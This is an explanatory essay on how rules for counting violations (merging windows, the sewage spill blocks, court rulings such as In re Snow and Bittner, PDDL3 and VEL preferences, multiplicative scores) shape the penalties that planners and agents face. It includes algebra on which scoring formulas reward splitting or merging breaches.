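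Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has terms for this. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes punctual obligations, which one must fulfil as soon as they arise, from maintenance obligations, which one must keep up until a deadline, and achievement obligations, which one must fulfil at least once before a deadline. Its examples are pandemic rules. A person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative, which is a maintenance obligation. A person in quarantine must also report it before they test negative, which is an achievement obligation.

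In their system, a violation is a step at which something is obligatory but false, so the number of violations depends on which steps the obligation is in force. They control this with a "repeater", which produces an obligation at the current step and copies itself to the next, until a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it.

For quarantine, the repeater produces the obligation at every step up to and including the negative test. It continues after a violation, which the paper notes as a difference from an earlier approach. For the report, the repeater produces nothing until the person either reports or tests negative. It then produces the obligation once and stops, so the person can fulfil or violate the duty to report only once, however long the period was.

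Suppose a step is a day. Someone tests positive on day 0 and stays in quarantine through day 6. They leave on day 7, stay out, test negative on day 10 and report on day 15. The table adds two variants that a designer might choose instead, and a punctual version of the duty to report.

| Obligation | Days in violation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance: stay in quarantine, duty continues after a violation | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 |
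| Maintenance: stay in quarantine, duty lapses at the first violation | 7 | 1 |
| Achievement: report by the negative test, duty ends at the deadline | 10 | 1 |
| Achievement: report by the negative test, duty continues until the report | 10 to 14 | 5 |
| Punctual: report on the day of the positive test | 0 | 1 |

If the duty to report ends at the deadline, a report on day 15 counts the same as a report on day 11 or none at all, so a person who has missed the deadline has no reason left to report. If the duty continues, each day of delay adds to the count, though the person has still missed only one report. The better choice depends on whether a late report is useful. A public health office can presumably still use a report that is a day late, while a reminder to vote is useless once the polls have closed.

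Soldà and colleagues also explain why an achievement obligation can't be treated simply as an obligation to make a temporal formula true. Anyone who pays by the end of January has also paid by the end of February and by the end of March. If obligations carry over to whatever follows from them, the duty to pay by the end of January implies a duty for every later deadline. Someone who never pays then violates all of them, and the count doesn't show how many duties anyone imposed. With repeaters, the program counts only the obligations that somebody wrote down.

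Their rules can still merge violations where a designer might not look. Under one rule, violating quarantine creates an obligation to pay a fine by the end of the month. The person in the table violates quarantine on four days, and the rule produces the same obligation each time. In this logic a statement is true or false at a given step, so producing the obligation four times has the same effect as producing it once. A person who waits until the last day of the month can settle all four days with one payment. Someone who pays on day 7 and goes out again on day 8 owes a second fine. If the fine is meant to be per day, the rule needs a separate obligation for each day, for instance with the date in its name.

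### How long a gap separates two collisions

So far, a breach has ended as soon as the conduct stopped, even for an instant, but sensors make that rule impractical. If a wheel sensor reads "dry" for one tick in the middle of a puddle, one visit is counted as two, and a car scraping along a wall may lose and regain contact many times a second. The count also depends on the length of the time step, since a half-second dry gap may appear in a record with half-second steps but not in one with one-second steps. Programs that count occurrences therefore often use a merging window, a time or distance within which repeated breaches count as one.

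Suppose the robot in run A spends eight seconds on dry floor between the lift puddle and the kitchen puddle, then 40 seconds on dry floor before it reaches the lift puddle again. With no minimum gap between violations, the run has three. With a minimum gap of ten seconds it has two, and with a minimum gap of a minute it has one. The designer should be able to explain the choice of minimum gap. For example, if the concern is that the robot leaves slippery tracks, even eight seconds on dry floor is long enough for it to leave tracks that make somebody fall.

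CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how hard such a rule is to get right. Its companion program ScenarioRunner stages traffic situations and checks how the driving software copes, and a check named CollisionTest looks for collisions. The changelog records two errors in it, in opposite directions. Until version 0.9.9, the test counted a collision as several hits if it pushed the vehicle a long way. Until version 0.9.10, it ignored multiple collisions with objects in the scenery. Errors like these matter because the count can go straight into a score: in version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard, as *SimLingo* (2025) describes it, each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60. (Version 2.1 has a new penalty formula, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).)

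A window can produce both kinds of error, counting one violation as several or several as one. A simple test with a five-metre window counts a new hit whenever the car touches something more than five metres from the last counted hit. If the car rams a van and pushes it 18 metres, the test counts four hits, one at the start and one each just after five, ten and 15 metres. To prevent this, a programmer might ignore further contact with the same object. But if the simulator gives all walls, poles and fences the same identity, a car that hits a pole and then a fence appears to have hit the same object twice, and the test doesn't count the fence.

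A time window also needs a starting point. If the window is five seconds and a car touches a parked van at 0, 3, 6 and 9 seconds, the count depends on when the five seconds begin. If they run from the last counted contact, the contacts at 0 and 6 seconds count and the other two don't. If every contact restarts the clock, whether or not it counted, only the first one counts. Under that second rule, any number of contacts count as a single collision as long as each comes less than five seconds after the one before.

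Many tests would use both time and distance, and it matters whether contacts must meet both conditions to be merged or only one. Suppose the car hits the van, then hits a cyclist a second later and two metres further on. If the program merges two contacts when they involve the same object within five seconds *or* lie within five metres of each other, it counts both collisions as one violation. If it requires both conditions, it counts the cyclist separately. The drawback of requiring both is that a car that stays in one place and nudges the van every six seconds commits a new violation each time. I would accept that drawback where people can get hurt, but it would be better still to merge only contacts with the same object.

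A merging window lets an optimiser commit more breaches without further penalty. Once the robot has crossed the lift puddle, it can cross the kitchen puddle without another penalty if it gets there before the window closes, so it has a reason to hurry. Without a window, it could only merge the two visits by staying wet all the way.

A program can also count each event separately. Foretellix, a company that makes software for testing automated vehicles, has a crash checker that runs on every collision event. According to its documentation, each collision gives both objects involved a crash interval of zero length, which can't be prolonged. The checker raises an issue for only one of the two objects, so a crash between two cars is counted once. Some other part of the software still has to decide when a scrape along a wall amounts to a new collision event.

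### Sewage spills in blocks of 12 and 24 hours

Regulators face the same choice. In England, storm overflows release sewage into rivers and the sea when rain fills the sewers, and the Environment Agency has water companies count these spills using the 12/24-hour method. All discharge in the 12 hours from the start of the first counts as one spill. After that, each 24-hour block with any discharge counts as one more. Once a 24-hour block passes with none, the next discharge starts a new 12-hour block.

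Three five-minute discharges, at 0, 24 and 48 hours, count as three spills because each falls in a different block (0 to 12 hours, 12 to 36 hours and 36 to 60 hours). One continuous 60-hour discharge also counts as three because it spans the same blocks, even though it lasts 240 times as long as the three short discharges combined.

| Discharge | Total time | Spills |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes at 0, 5 and 10 hours | 15 minutes | 1 |
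| Five minutes at 0, 24 and 48 hours | 15 minutes | 3 |
| Continuous for 60 hours | 60 hours | 3 |
| Five minutes a day for 30 days | 2.5 hours | 30 |
| Continuous for 30 days | 720 hours | 31 |

The method merges short discharges that come close together, as a merging window does, but it counts a long one as more than one spill. In effect, it counts by time step, with very long steps. A discharge can therefore continue without adding to the count only until the end of its block.

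Because the blocks start with the first discharge, an earlier discharge can change how a later one counts. A 20-hour discharge on its own runs past the first 12-hour block and counts as two spills. If a five-minute discharge started 13 hours earlier, the 20-hour discharge fits inside the 24-hour block that follows the first 12 hours and counts as one. The five-minute discharge also counts as one, so the total is still two.

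The number of spills still gives a fair idea of how many days an overflow was active, which is roughly what a swimmer wants to know. It is a very poor measure of how much sewage went into the river. The hours of discharge, which the agency also publishes, are a better guide to that, though they don't measure volume either.

### One offence that lasts three years

A prosecutor may want to divide continuous conduct into several offences. The US Supreme Court considered such an attempt in *In re Snow* (1887). A federal law made it an offence for a man in the territories to cohabit with more than one woman. Prosecutors in Utah charged Lorenzo Snow, a Mormon leader, in three indictments, identical except for their dates, which covered 1883, 1884 and the first eleven months of 1885. The trial court convicted him on all three and gave him the maximum of six months in prison and a $300 fine for each.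 After serving the first six months, Snow petitioned for his release.

The Supreme Court decided in Snow's favour, reasoning that cohabitation is by nature continuous, unlike an isolated act. Snow had lived in the same way for 35 months, and nothing had happened at the turn of the year to end one offence and begin another. If prosecutors could divide the period into years, they could also divide it into months, for a total of 17½ years in prison and $10,500 in fines, or into weeks, for 74 years, and so on without limit. This is close to Frege's point about the concept "red", because any part of a period of cohabitation is itself cohabitation, so the concept doesn't determine a unit for counting.

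The Court relied on a 1777 English case, *Crepps v. Durden*, in which a baker had received four convictions for selling hot loaves on one Sunday. The English court let only one conviction stand because the offence was working at one's trade on the Lord's Day, which the baker had done once, however many loaves he sold. Unlike the English law, whose unit was the Sunday, the law against cohabitation contained no unit for counting offences, and the Supreme Court did not allow the prosecutors to supply one after the fact.

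The Court held that a continuing offence of this kind can be committed only once before the prosecution begins, but that what the offender does afterwards can be a new offence. Otherwise, a man convicted once could have carried on for life without being convicted again. In terms of the automata above, the charge triggers the reset, even if the conduct has not stopped. A designer could copy this by having a supervisor's warning end the current violation, so that a robot that stays in the puddle after the warning starts a second one.

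The ruling protects the defendant from having one offence arbitrarily split into many, but it also means that prolonging the offence adds no penalty until somebody brings a charge. Three years of cohabitation carried the same maximum penalty as one. A legislature can change this by defining the unit in the law, as the US Congress did in the Clean Water Act, which sets civil penalties per day for each violation. The cohabitation law defined the offence as living with more than one woman, so a man with five wives committed it once, just like a man with two.

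## Counting by object, person or rule

If the law had counted each wife beyond the first, those two men would have had different numbers of violations. In PDDL3, a language for describing planning problems, an author can choose between such ways of counting by moving one line of code. The language has built-in soft constraints called preferences. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long explain how to count violations of them in a 2006 paper for the *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning* at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning.

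### One preference for a group, or one for each member

Their example is a preference that all tourists visit Paris at some point in the plan. An author can write it like this:

```
(preference VisitParis
  (forall (?x - tourist)
    (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

The word `forall` is a quantifier, which applies whatever follows it to every tourist. Here it stands inside the preference, so there is one preference about the whole group, and a plan violates it once if anybody fails to reach Paris. The author can also put the quantifier outside:

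```
(forall (?x - tourist)
  (preference VisitParis
    (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

Now there is a separate preference for each tourist, all with the same name, and the number of violations is the number of tourists who miss Paris.

An expression called `is-violated` passes this number to the metric, the formula that the planner minimises. Its value is the number of distinct preferences with a given name that the plan leaves unsatisfied. One of the metrics in the paper adds ten points for each unit of fuel and one point for each violation of VisitParis:

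```
(:metric minimize
  (+ (* 10 (fuel-used))
     (is-violated VisitParis)))
```

Suppose there are 30 tourists, and driving them to Paris uses two units of fuel. With the quantifier outside, staying away adds 30 points and going adds 20, so the planner takes them. With the quantifier inside, staying away adds only 1 point, so the planner doesn't take them.

The author could restore the balance by giving the single preference a weight of 30. But if one tourist falls ill and can't travel, the plan incurs all 30 points whether or not the other 29 travel, so the planner saves fuel by leaving everybody behind. With the quantifier outside, the trip would still be worth making, because it would incur 21 points instead of the 30 for leaving everybody behind.

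An online guide to the language by Green and Dolejsi describes `is-violated` as the number of times a plan violates a constraint. That description is easy to misread, because each preference about Paris is either true or false of the whole plan. A test problem from the 2006 planning competition has a preference that each truck visit each market at most once. If a truck goes back to the same market nine times, that still counts as one violation. Gerevini and Long suggest that a later version of the language could measure degrees of violation, such as how long a breach lasted.

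### Preferences attached to an action

PDDL3 does count repetitions when a preference belongs to an action's precondition, the condition that should hold when the action starts. The planner checks the preference in each state where the agent performs the action, so performing it three times can produce up to three violations. In the same volume, Baier, Hussell and colleagues describe a competition planner in which the action adds 1 to a counter whenever its preferred condition is false.

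In the competition problem with the markets, trucks buy goods and take them to a depot. The `drive` action has a preference that a truck leave no purchased goods behind at the market. The quantifier over goods is inside the preference, so each departure counts as at most one violation, however many kinds of goods the truck leaves behind. A truck that leaves one kind behind in each of five departures has five violations.

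The number of violations therefore depends on how much work the author includes in one action. Suppose a warehouse robot has to load ten crates, with a soft constraint that it should load only when nobody is in the loading bay. The author attaches this constraint to the action `load-crate`, which loads one crate and takes one minute. If somebody is in the bay the whole time, loading the ten crates produces ten violations.

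An engineer then adds an action `load-pallet`, with the same preference, which stacks ten crates and moves them together in ten minutes. The person in the bay still spends ten minutes beside a moving machine, but the plan has only one violation, so the planner chooses the pallet. If the pallet took only one minute, the lower count would reflect a real improvement. An engineer could also divide `load-crate` into lifting, carrying and setting down, each with its own copy of the preference, which would give 30 violations for the original ten minutes.

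A better measure in this case would be the number of minutes the robot works near a person. Each action can add its minutes to a running total, which the author can include in the metric. Splitting or combining actions then makes no difference unless it changes the time.

### A violation for each stolen object

Violation enumeration language, or VEL, gives a designer the same choice between counting a group once and counting each member. It adds objects to linear temporal logic. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, use it for a version of the shopping robot in which the store sells two things, a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. Its rule against shoplifting is

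⟨o⟩.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)).

G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the robot must never leave while holding an object o that it hasn't bought. The angle brackets mark o as a "costly" variable. A binding assigns a particular object to o, and the violation cost of the rule is the number of bindings for which the rest of the formula is false. The second rule, ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)), says that the robot should eventually leave with each object. The violation costs of the possible outcomes are as follows:

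| What the robot leaves with | Cost under the shoplifting rule | Cost under the shopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| One object, paid for | 0 | 1 |
| Both objects, one paid for | 1 | 0 |
| Both objects, neither paid for | 2 | 0 |

The shoplifting rule still has the higher priority, so the robot buys one object and leaves. If the designer replaced the costly variable in the shopping rule with an ordinary "for all", the first two rows would both have a cost of 1 under that rule. The robot would then have no reason to buy anything, since it can't bring everything.

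Kasenberg and colleagues explain in their later paper on the planner that a costly variable is equivalent to a separate rule for every object, with all the rules weighted equally. The glasses and the watch therefore count the same, whatever they are worth to the owner. When a user asks why the robot bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. In that case, it would have bought the watch instead.

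The robot can also describe its rules in English, but the description leaves out how it counts violations, so an auditor would have to look at the formula. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues keep the sentences simple by translating a costly variable as if it meant "for all". The robot therefore says that it must leave the store "while holding everything", which sounds as if bringing one object were no better than bringing none.

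Suppose the store ties the glasses and the watch together and lists them as one gift set. Stealing both now counts as one violation instead of two, though the store loses the same goods. Under the original priorities, this doesn't lead the robot to steal, because avoiding even one theft takes priority over any number of missing objects. It could matter if the designer used weights instead.

Suppose the robot has no money, each stolen object adds 3 to its penalty, and each thing missing from the owner's list adds 2. If the list names two objects that are sold separately, the penalty is 4 for leaving empty-handed, 5 for stealing one and 6 for stealing both, so the robot steals nothing. If the store sells the two as a set that counts as one object, the penalty for stealing it is 3. The penalty for leaving without it is still 4 because the list names two things, so the robot steals the set.

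As with Frege's boots, which can be counted as one pair or two boots, the count depends on the unit chosen, and here it also affects the penalty. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a store lists 100 screws individually, stealing one box of them counts as 100 violations, while stealing a watch counts as one. Counting by price would avoid both problems if the rule is meant to prevent loss to the store.

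### Counting pairs

When a VEL rule has two costly variables, the cost is the number of pairs that violate it. Suppose an office program has a rule against sending any document d to a person p who isn't cleared to read it, and it sends one email with three documents to four people without clearance. If d and p are both costly, there are 12 violations. If only p is costly and the rule says "for all documents", there are four, one for each person who received something. If only d is costly, there are three.

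Counting pairs makes sense if each document contains a different secret, because the harm grows each time a person learns another secret. But the program can reduce its count by combining the three documents into one file. The number of pairs falls from 12 to four, although the same four people have read the same three secrets. Counting people would give four in both cases.

If both variables range over the same kind of object, a rule may also count each pair twice. One of the competition preferences in Gerevini and Long's paper is that no two trucks should be at the same market at the same time. Its quantifier covers every market, every first truck and every second truck. When trucks A and B meet, the preference is therefore violated twice, once with A as the first truck and once with B. If three trucks meet, there are six violations. The metric gives each violation a weight of 2, so each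 meeting of two trucks adds 4. This is fine if the author chose the weight with double counting in mind, but a reader of only the English description would expect 2.

Constraint programming, in which a program chooses values for a set of variables, has a well-studied version of this choice. Its all-different constraint requires every variable to have a different value. Hebrard, Marx and colleagues (2014), in *Soft Constraints of Difference and Equality*, give the example of a timetable in which all of a student's courses should take place at different times. If no timetable achieves this, the program needs a way to compare the ones that fail. Petit, Régin and Bessière proposed two costs in 2001:

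- The variable-based cost is the smallest number of variables that would have to change. With n variables, it equals n minus the number of different values in use.
- The graph-based cost is the number of pairs of variables with the same value. A value that k variables share contributes k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

Suppose the variables are a student's exams and the letters are time slots:

| Slots of the exams | Exams to move | Clashing pairs |
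|---|---|---|
| a, a, b, b | 2 | 2 |
| a, a, a, b | 2 | 3 |
| a, a, a, b, b, c, c | 4 | 5 |
| a, a, a, a, b, c, d | 3 | 6 |

The first two timetables require moving the same number of exams but differ in the number of pairs. In *A Hyper-Arc Consistency Algorithm for the Soft Alldifferent Constraint*, van Hoeve calls the pair count "more refined" and uses it, probably for this reason.

A more refined count isn't necessarily better for the student, though. She can sit only one exam in each slot, so she can take three of her seven exams under the third timetable and four under the last one. But the third has fewer clashing pairs, 5 against 6. The number of exams to move is the right measure for her because it equals the number she will miss. Pairs would be the right unit for radio transmitters if each one interferes with every other transmitter on its frequency.

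The two counts also grow at different rates. If ten exams are in one slot, nine have to move, but there are 45 clashing pairs. If the program counts pairs, a weight tuned on small timetables could therefore make clashes far too important on large ones.

### One act that breaks several rules

An agent can also break several rules with one action. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, counts these violations for reinforcement-learning agents. For each state and action, a theorem-proving program works out from the facts and rules which statements ought to be true and which are true. Each different statement that ought to be true but that the program can't establish counts as one violation.

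One purpose of the count is to handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when an agent violates another obligation. The standard example in philosophy is the pair of rules "do not kill" and "if you do kill, kill gently." An earlier version of Neufeld's method gave the same penalty to any action with at least one violation, so it penalized gentle and brutal killings equally. Counting assigns one violation to a gentle killing and two to a brutal one.

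Neufeld tests this in a game called Travelling Merchant. A merchant crosses a map, collecting wood and ore to sell at a market on the far side. In some areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by handing over its goods. Under a set of rules that Neufeld calls "pacifist", the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but must negotiate if bandits attack it there.

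The merchant must cross one dangerous area on the map, so it can't avoid breaking the first rule. Under the earlier method, fighting and negotiating had the same penalty, so the merchant fought to keep its goods. With violation counting, fighting breaks both rules and negotiating breaks only the first, so the merchant negotiated and handed over its goods. Under both methods, it stayed out of a second dangerous area that it could avoid.

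Neufeld then changed the map to include four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant could either choose to enter the second and meet no more danger, or avoid it and have to pass through the other two. It entered the second, and negotiated whenever bandits attacked. On this route, it broke the rule against dangerous areas twice instead of three times.

While learning this route, the merchant receives a penalty of 1 for any step that breaks at least one rule, however many it breaks. It first looks for the action with the lowest expected total of these penalties, with later penalties discounted. It compares violation counts only if several actions tie, and considers wood, ore and the market only after that.

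As a result, the method prefers one step that breaks five rules to two steps that break one rule each. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 1 for the first and up to 1.99 for the second. Neufeld's conclusion that the policy minimises the expected total number of violations is correct only if each bad step counts as one violation. Like Safety Gym's combined cost, the penalty gives an agent an incentive to commit breaches at the same time.

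Neufeld considers giving larger penalties to actions that violate more rules. But somebody would have to choose the sizes of the penalties, and in a complicated environment it is hard to predict how they would change the agent's behaviour. Using the count only to break ties avoids that choice, but it still treats all violations in a step as equal. An agent that can't avoid killing would therefore be indifferent between killing brutally and killing gently while breaking some trivial rule. Neufeld mentions weighted violations as a possible extension.

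### Writing one rule as two

Suppose a hospital merges the safety manuals of two departments, and both contain the rule that delivery robots must keep to walking pace. Under Neufeld's definition, the two copies require the same statement to be true, so a robot that goes too fast commits one violation. An older algorithm for the same system counted the rules that conflicted with an action, so it would count two. Adding up weights, as VEL does for rules of equal priority, would also double the penalty.

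Removing identical statements doesn't help if the departments used different words. If one manual says "walking pace" and the other says "under 5 km/h", the prover has two statements to check, and a robot at 8 km/h violates both. Suppose the robot is late and can make up the time either by speeding or by taking a shortcut that briefly blocks a fire door. Each option would have one violation if there were a single speed rule, but with two rules speeding has two, so the robot blocks the fire door, even though nobody at the hospital decided that speeding was worse.

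An auditor could look for pairs of rules that an agent nearly always breaks together. Such a pair may be two wordings of one rule, or the rules may protect two different things that happen to be at risk at the same time. For example, a robot that speeds through a ward while playing loud music may break a safety rule and a noise rule on every trip, and the second violation adds to the harm.

Splitting a rule into parts can be useful. Suppose the robot must keep each parcel upright and covered. If this is one rule, the robot has no reason to keep a parcel covered after the parcel has fallen over. Splitting it into two rules gives the robot a reason, because leaving the parcel uncovered is then a second violation. But for a rule such as "lock the front door and the back door", counting a single violation may be more accurate, since locking one door does little good if a burglar can use the other.

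A person or firm may write the rules used to count its own violations. A firm that reports how many safety rules it broke each year could replace five specific rules with one general rule and report fewer violations for the same conduct. The two years' counts would be comparable only if the firm applied the old list to both years.

### Five reports or 272 accounts

In *Bittner v. United States*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether to count violations by the form or by the foreign accounts that belonged on it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, people in the United States whose foreign accounts hold more than $10,000 in total must report them to the government every year. The penalty for breaking this law non-wilfully is up to $10,000 per violation.

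Alexandru Bittner, a US and Romanian citizen, filed late reports for 2007 to 2011 and left out many of his accounts. According to Midpage's *Bittner v. United States*, he later filed corrected reports that listed 61, 51, 53, 53 and 54 accounts. The government accepted the corrections and didn't accuse him of acting wilfully. It counted each account in each year as a violation, which made 272 violations and a penalty of $2.72 million. Counting each report once would have made five violations and a maximum penalty of $50,000.

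The lower courts disagreed. In February 2023, the Supreme Court decided 5–4 that the limit applies to each report, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bittner v. United States*.

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law creates a duty to file a report, and that a person either files one that meets the requirements or fails to. The provision on non-wilful violations doesn't mention accounts, but for some wilful violations Congress had tied the maximum penalty to the balance in the account, so it knew how to make penalties depend on accounts when it wanted to. The majority also objected that counting accounts could make the penalty for an honest mistake larger than for a deliberate one. In a part of the opinion that only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, Gorsuch added that courts should resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the person who has to pay it.

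Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, counted one violation for each account a person fails to report. The law and its regulations require people to report each relationship with a foreign bank, and each account is such a relationship. On this reading, the annual form is only the means of reporting, and someone who leaves 50 accounts off it has failed to do 50 things the law required. Barrett also pointed to an exception for people with a reasonable excuse, which applies only if they properly reported the balance in "the account". That wording suggests that a violation concerns a particular account.

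One detail of the regulations fits the majority's view better. People with more than 25 foreign accounts can file a shorter report and supply the details of each account only on request (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Bittner had more than 50 accounts in each of the five years, so he could have filed correct reports without describing each account.

If violations are counted per report, a person who leaves one account off the form faces no further penalty for leaving off the rest. This would be an obvious loophole for a planner. It matters less here because someone who omits accounts to take advantage of the count is acting wilfully and faces the higher penalties.

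Neither count measures how much money went unreported. A person who fails to report a million dollars in a single account commits one violation a year under either reading. If the same million is spread over 50 accounts, the majority still counts one violation and the dissent counts 50.

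## How the scoring formula rewards splitting, merging and prolonging

A penalty of 5% of the unreported money would be the same in those two cases, because the total is a million dollars whether it sits in one account or in 50. The difference in penalty comes from the scoring formula, the function that turns counted violations into a penalty. Depending on the formula, an optimiser can lower its penalty by dividing its breaches or by joining them, and a little algebra shows which.

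Let m be the size of one counted violation, for example the number of seconds in one visit to wet floor. Let g(m) be the penalty for a violation of size m, with g(0) = 0. The program adds up the penalties for all violations in a run.

### One violation or two

Suppose an agent is going to commit a breach of size a + b. As a single violation it costs g(a + b), and as two violations it costs g(a) + g(b). So merging pays when

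g(a + b) < g(a) + g(b),

and splitting pays when

g(a + b) > g(a) + g(b).

The agent is indifferent only if the two sides are equal. If a designer wants this for every a and b, and also wants a larger violation to receive a larger penalty, the formula must be g(m) = cm, where c is a fixed penalty per unit of size.

To see why, let c be the penalty for a violation of size 1. A violation of size n must carry the same penalty as n violations of size 1, so g(n) = cn. Similarly, n violations of size 1/n must together carry the same penalty as one violation of size 1, so g(1/n) = c/n. A violation of size k/n must carry the same penalty as k violations of size 1/n, so g(k/n) = ck/n, which covers every fraction. A size such as √2 isn't a fraction, but it lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so its penalty must lie between 1.41c and 1.42c. Closer fractions narrow this range, and c√2 is the only value that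 fits them all.

Only the last step needs g to be increasing. Without that assumption, some strange functions also satisfy the equation, but they are unbounded on every interval, however short, and nobody would use one in a planner. If the program measures size in whole time steps, the first step of the argument is enough.

For other formulas, an auditor can look at the average penalty per unit, g(m)/m. If it falls as m grows, merging violations lowers the total penalty, because each part is penalized at a lower rate than it would be alone. If it rises, splitting a violation lowers the total penalty instead.

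### Twelve seconds of wet floor

Suppose a robot spends a total of 12 seconds on wet floor, as in run A, and can divide that time in any way.

| Penalty for each violation | One of 12 seconds | Four of 3 seconds | Twelve of 1 second | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 | Merging |
| Capped: 1 per second, at most 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 | Merging |
| Square of the seconds | 144 | 36 | 12 | Splitting |
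| Allowance: 1 per second after the first 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Splitting |
| Linear: 1 per second | 12 | 12 | 12 | Neither |

A flat penalty per visit makes twelve one-second visits count 12 times as much as one 12-second visit. A designer might instead square the length of each visit to discourage long breaches. This works, but it also cuts the penalty for the same 12 seconds by more than 90% if the robot steps onto a dry tile after each second.

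An allowance for brief contact applies to every violation, so a robot that leaves the water every three seconds can spend a total of an hour in it without penalty. The designer can avoid this by granting the allowance once per run instead of once per violation. The penalty is then 12 − 3 = 9 in all three columns.

A formula can also reward splitting at some lengths and merging at others. Suppose the penalty for each violation is 9 plus the square of its length in seconds. One violation of 12 seconds adds 153 to the total and twelve of one second add 120, but four of three seconds add only 72, the lowest total for any equal division. An optimiser would settle on violations of about three seconds. If a log contains many violations of nearly the same length, the formula is a likely reason.

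The rule that counted only visits of more than five seconds also rewards both merging and splitting. Two ten-second visits count as two violations. Joining them reduces the count to one, while splitting them into five-second visits reduces it to zero.

### Staying longer, and filling the gap

Prolonging a violation from m to m + 1 seconds adds g(m + 1) − g(m) to the charge. Under the flat charge, this is zero once the violation has begun, so any small gain is enough to keep the robot in the water. Under the cap, extra seconds add nothing after the fifth, and under the allowance, they add nothing until the fourth. Under the square, each second adds more than the last, so the thirteenth adds 169 − 144 = 25. Under the linear charge, every second adds 1.

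The table holds the total at 12 seconds, but merging usually adds wet time. On a real floor, two visits to a puddle have a dry gap between them, and the robot can join them only by staying wet during the gap. If the visits last a and b seconds and the gap lasts h, merging lowers the total penalty when g(a + h + b) < g(a) + g(b).

Recall the robot that crosses a puddle in four seconds, waits ten seconds at a desk and crosses back. It can wait on dry floor or in the puddle, so the comparison is between g(18) and twice g(4):

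- A flat charge gives 1 against 2, so the robot waits in the puddle.
- A linear charge gives 18 against 8, so it waits on dry floor.
- A charge equal to the square root of the seconds gives 4.24 against 4, so it also waits on dry floor, although this formula favours merging when there is no gap to fill.
- A fixed fee F plus 1 per second gives F + 18 against 2F + 8, so it waits in the puddle if F is more than 10.

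Any fixed penalty per violation is worth checking, because it sets the longest gap between violations that an agent will fill by continuing to break the constraint. Sometimes designers intend this effect, as with the weight on crossing the centre line in the experiment with two obstacles.

### Penalties that multiply

Some scores start at 1 and are multiplied by a constant factor below 1 for each violation. With a factor of 0.7, an episode scores 0.7 after one violation, 0.49 after two and 0.343 after three. The first violation lowers the score by 0.3, the second by 0.21 and the sixth by only about 0.05.

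Each further violation in an episode lowers the score by less than the one before, so averaging over episodes rewards an agent for grouping its violations. Suppose an agent commits two violations in two episodes. With one in each, both episodes score 0.7, and so the average is 0.7. With both in the same episode, the scores are 0.49 and 1, and the average is 0.745, which is 0.045 higher for the same violations. For a factor p, the gain is (1 − p)²/2, which is positive for any p between 0 and 1.

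With more violations the effect becomes large. Ten violations spread over ten episodes average 0.7, while nine clean episodes and one with all ten average about 0.90. A developer who compares two driving programs on such an average could therefore prefer one that occasionally goes badly wrong to one that makes a small mistake on every trip. That may even be the right preference if, say, the first mistake already forces the passenger to take over, but the formula makes the choice whether or not anybody has thought about it. (Where the score also grows with the distance covered, as on the CARLA leaderboard, stopping early can pay as well.)

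Averaging the logarithms of the scores removes the advantage. The logarithm of 0.7 is about −0.357 and the logarithm of 0.49 is twice that, so each violation subtracts the same 0.357 wherever it falls. *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) uses this conversion to turn problems in which probabilities multiply into problems in which weights add. For the two episodes, averaging logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the scores, which is 0.7 in both cases. The drawback is that a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however many episodes there are.

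A multiplied penalty is also the same for small and large violations unless the factor depends on their size. If each contact counts as one violation, a car that scrapes a wall for ten seconds and one that touches it for an instant both score 0.7. Multiplying by 0.7 for each second of contact, so that m seconds score 0.7 to the power m, would fix this within an episode, but the incentive to concentrate violations in a few episodes would remain.

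### The sum or the worst violation

A program can judge a plan by its worst violation instead of adding up all of them. Both methods have a long history in constraint programming. In weighted problems, each constraint has a penalty, and a solution's score is the sum of the penalties for the constraints it fails. In fuzzy problems, each constraint is satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1, and a solution's score is the lowest degree, so degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 0.8. Bistarelli and colleagues compare the two methods to the two sides of a dispute in welfare economics over whether to maximise total utility or the utility of whoever is worst off.

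Taking only the largest penalty has one clear advantage for anybody who maintains a list of rules: a duplicate rule doesn't change the score, provided that both versions have the same weight. When a hospital's two manuals both told the robot to keep to walking pace, adding the weights doubled the penalty for speeding. Taking the maximum would have left the penalty unchanged, even if the manuals worded the rule differently.

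The price of this is that repetition makes no difference either. A robot that speeds a hundred times gets the same score as one that speeds once. Bistarelli and colleagues prove that no cleverer formula escapes the dilemma. They consider any operation that combines two levels of violation into one, subject to a few mild conditions:

- The order and grouping of the violations don't matter.
- Combining a violation with "no violation" leaves it unchanged.
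- Making one of the violations worse never improves the result.

Their levels are ordered from no violation at the bottom to complete failure at the top. An operation for combining levels ignores duplicates if combining any level a with itself gives a. The first theorem is that the only such operation is the maximum, which returns the worse of two levels. To prove it, let b be a level no worse than a. Combining a with b can't give a better level than combining a with no violation, which gives a. It also can't give a worse level than combining a with itself, which also gives a. So the result must be a.

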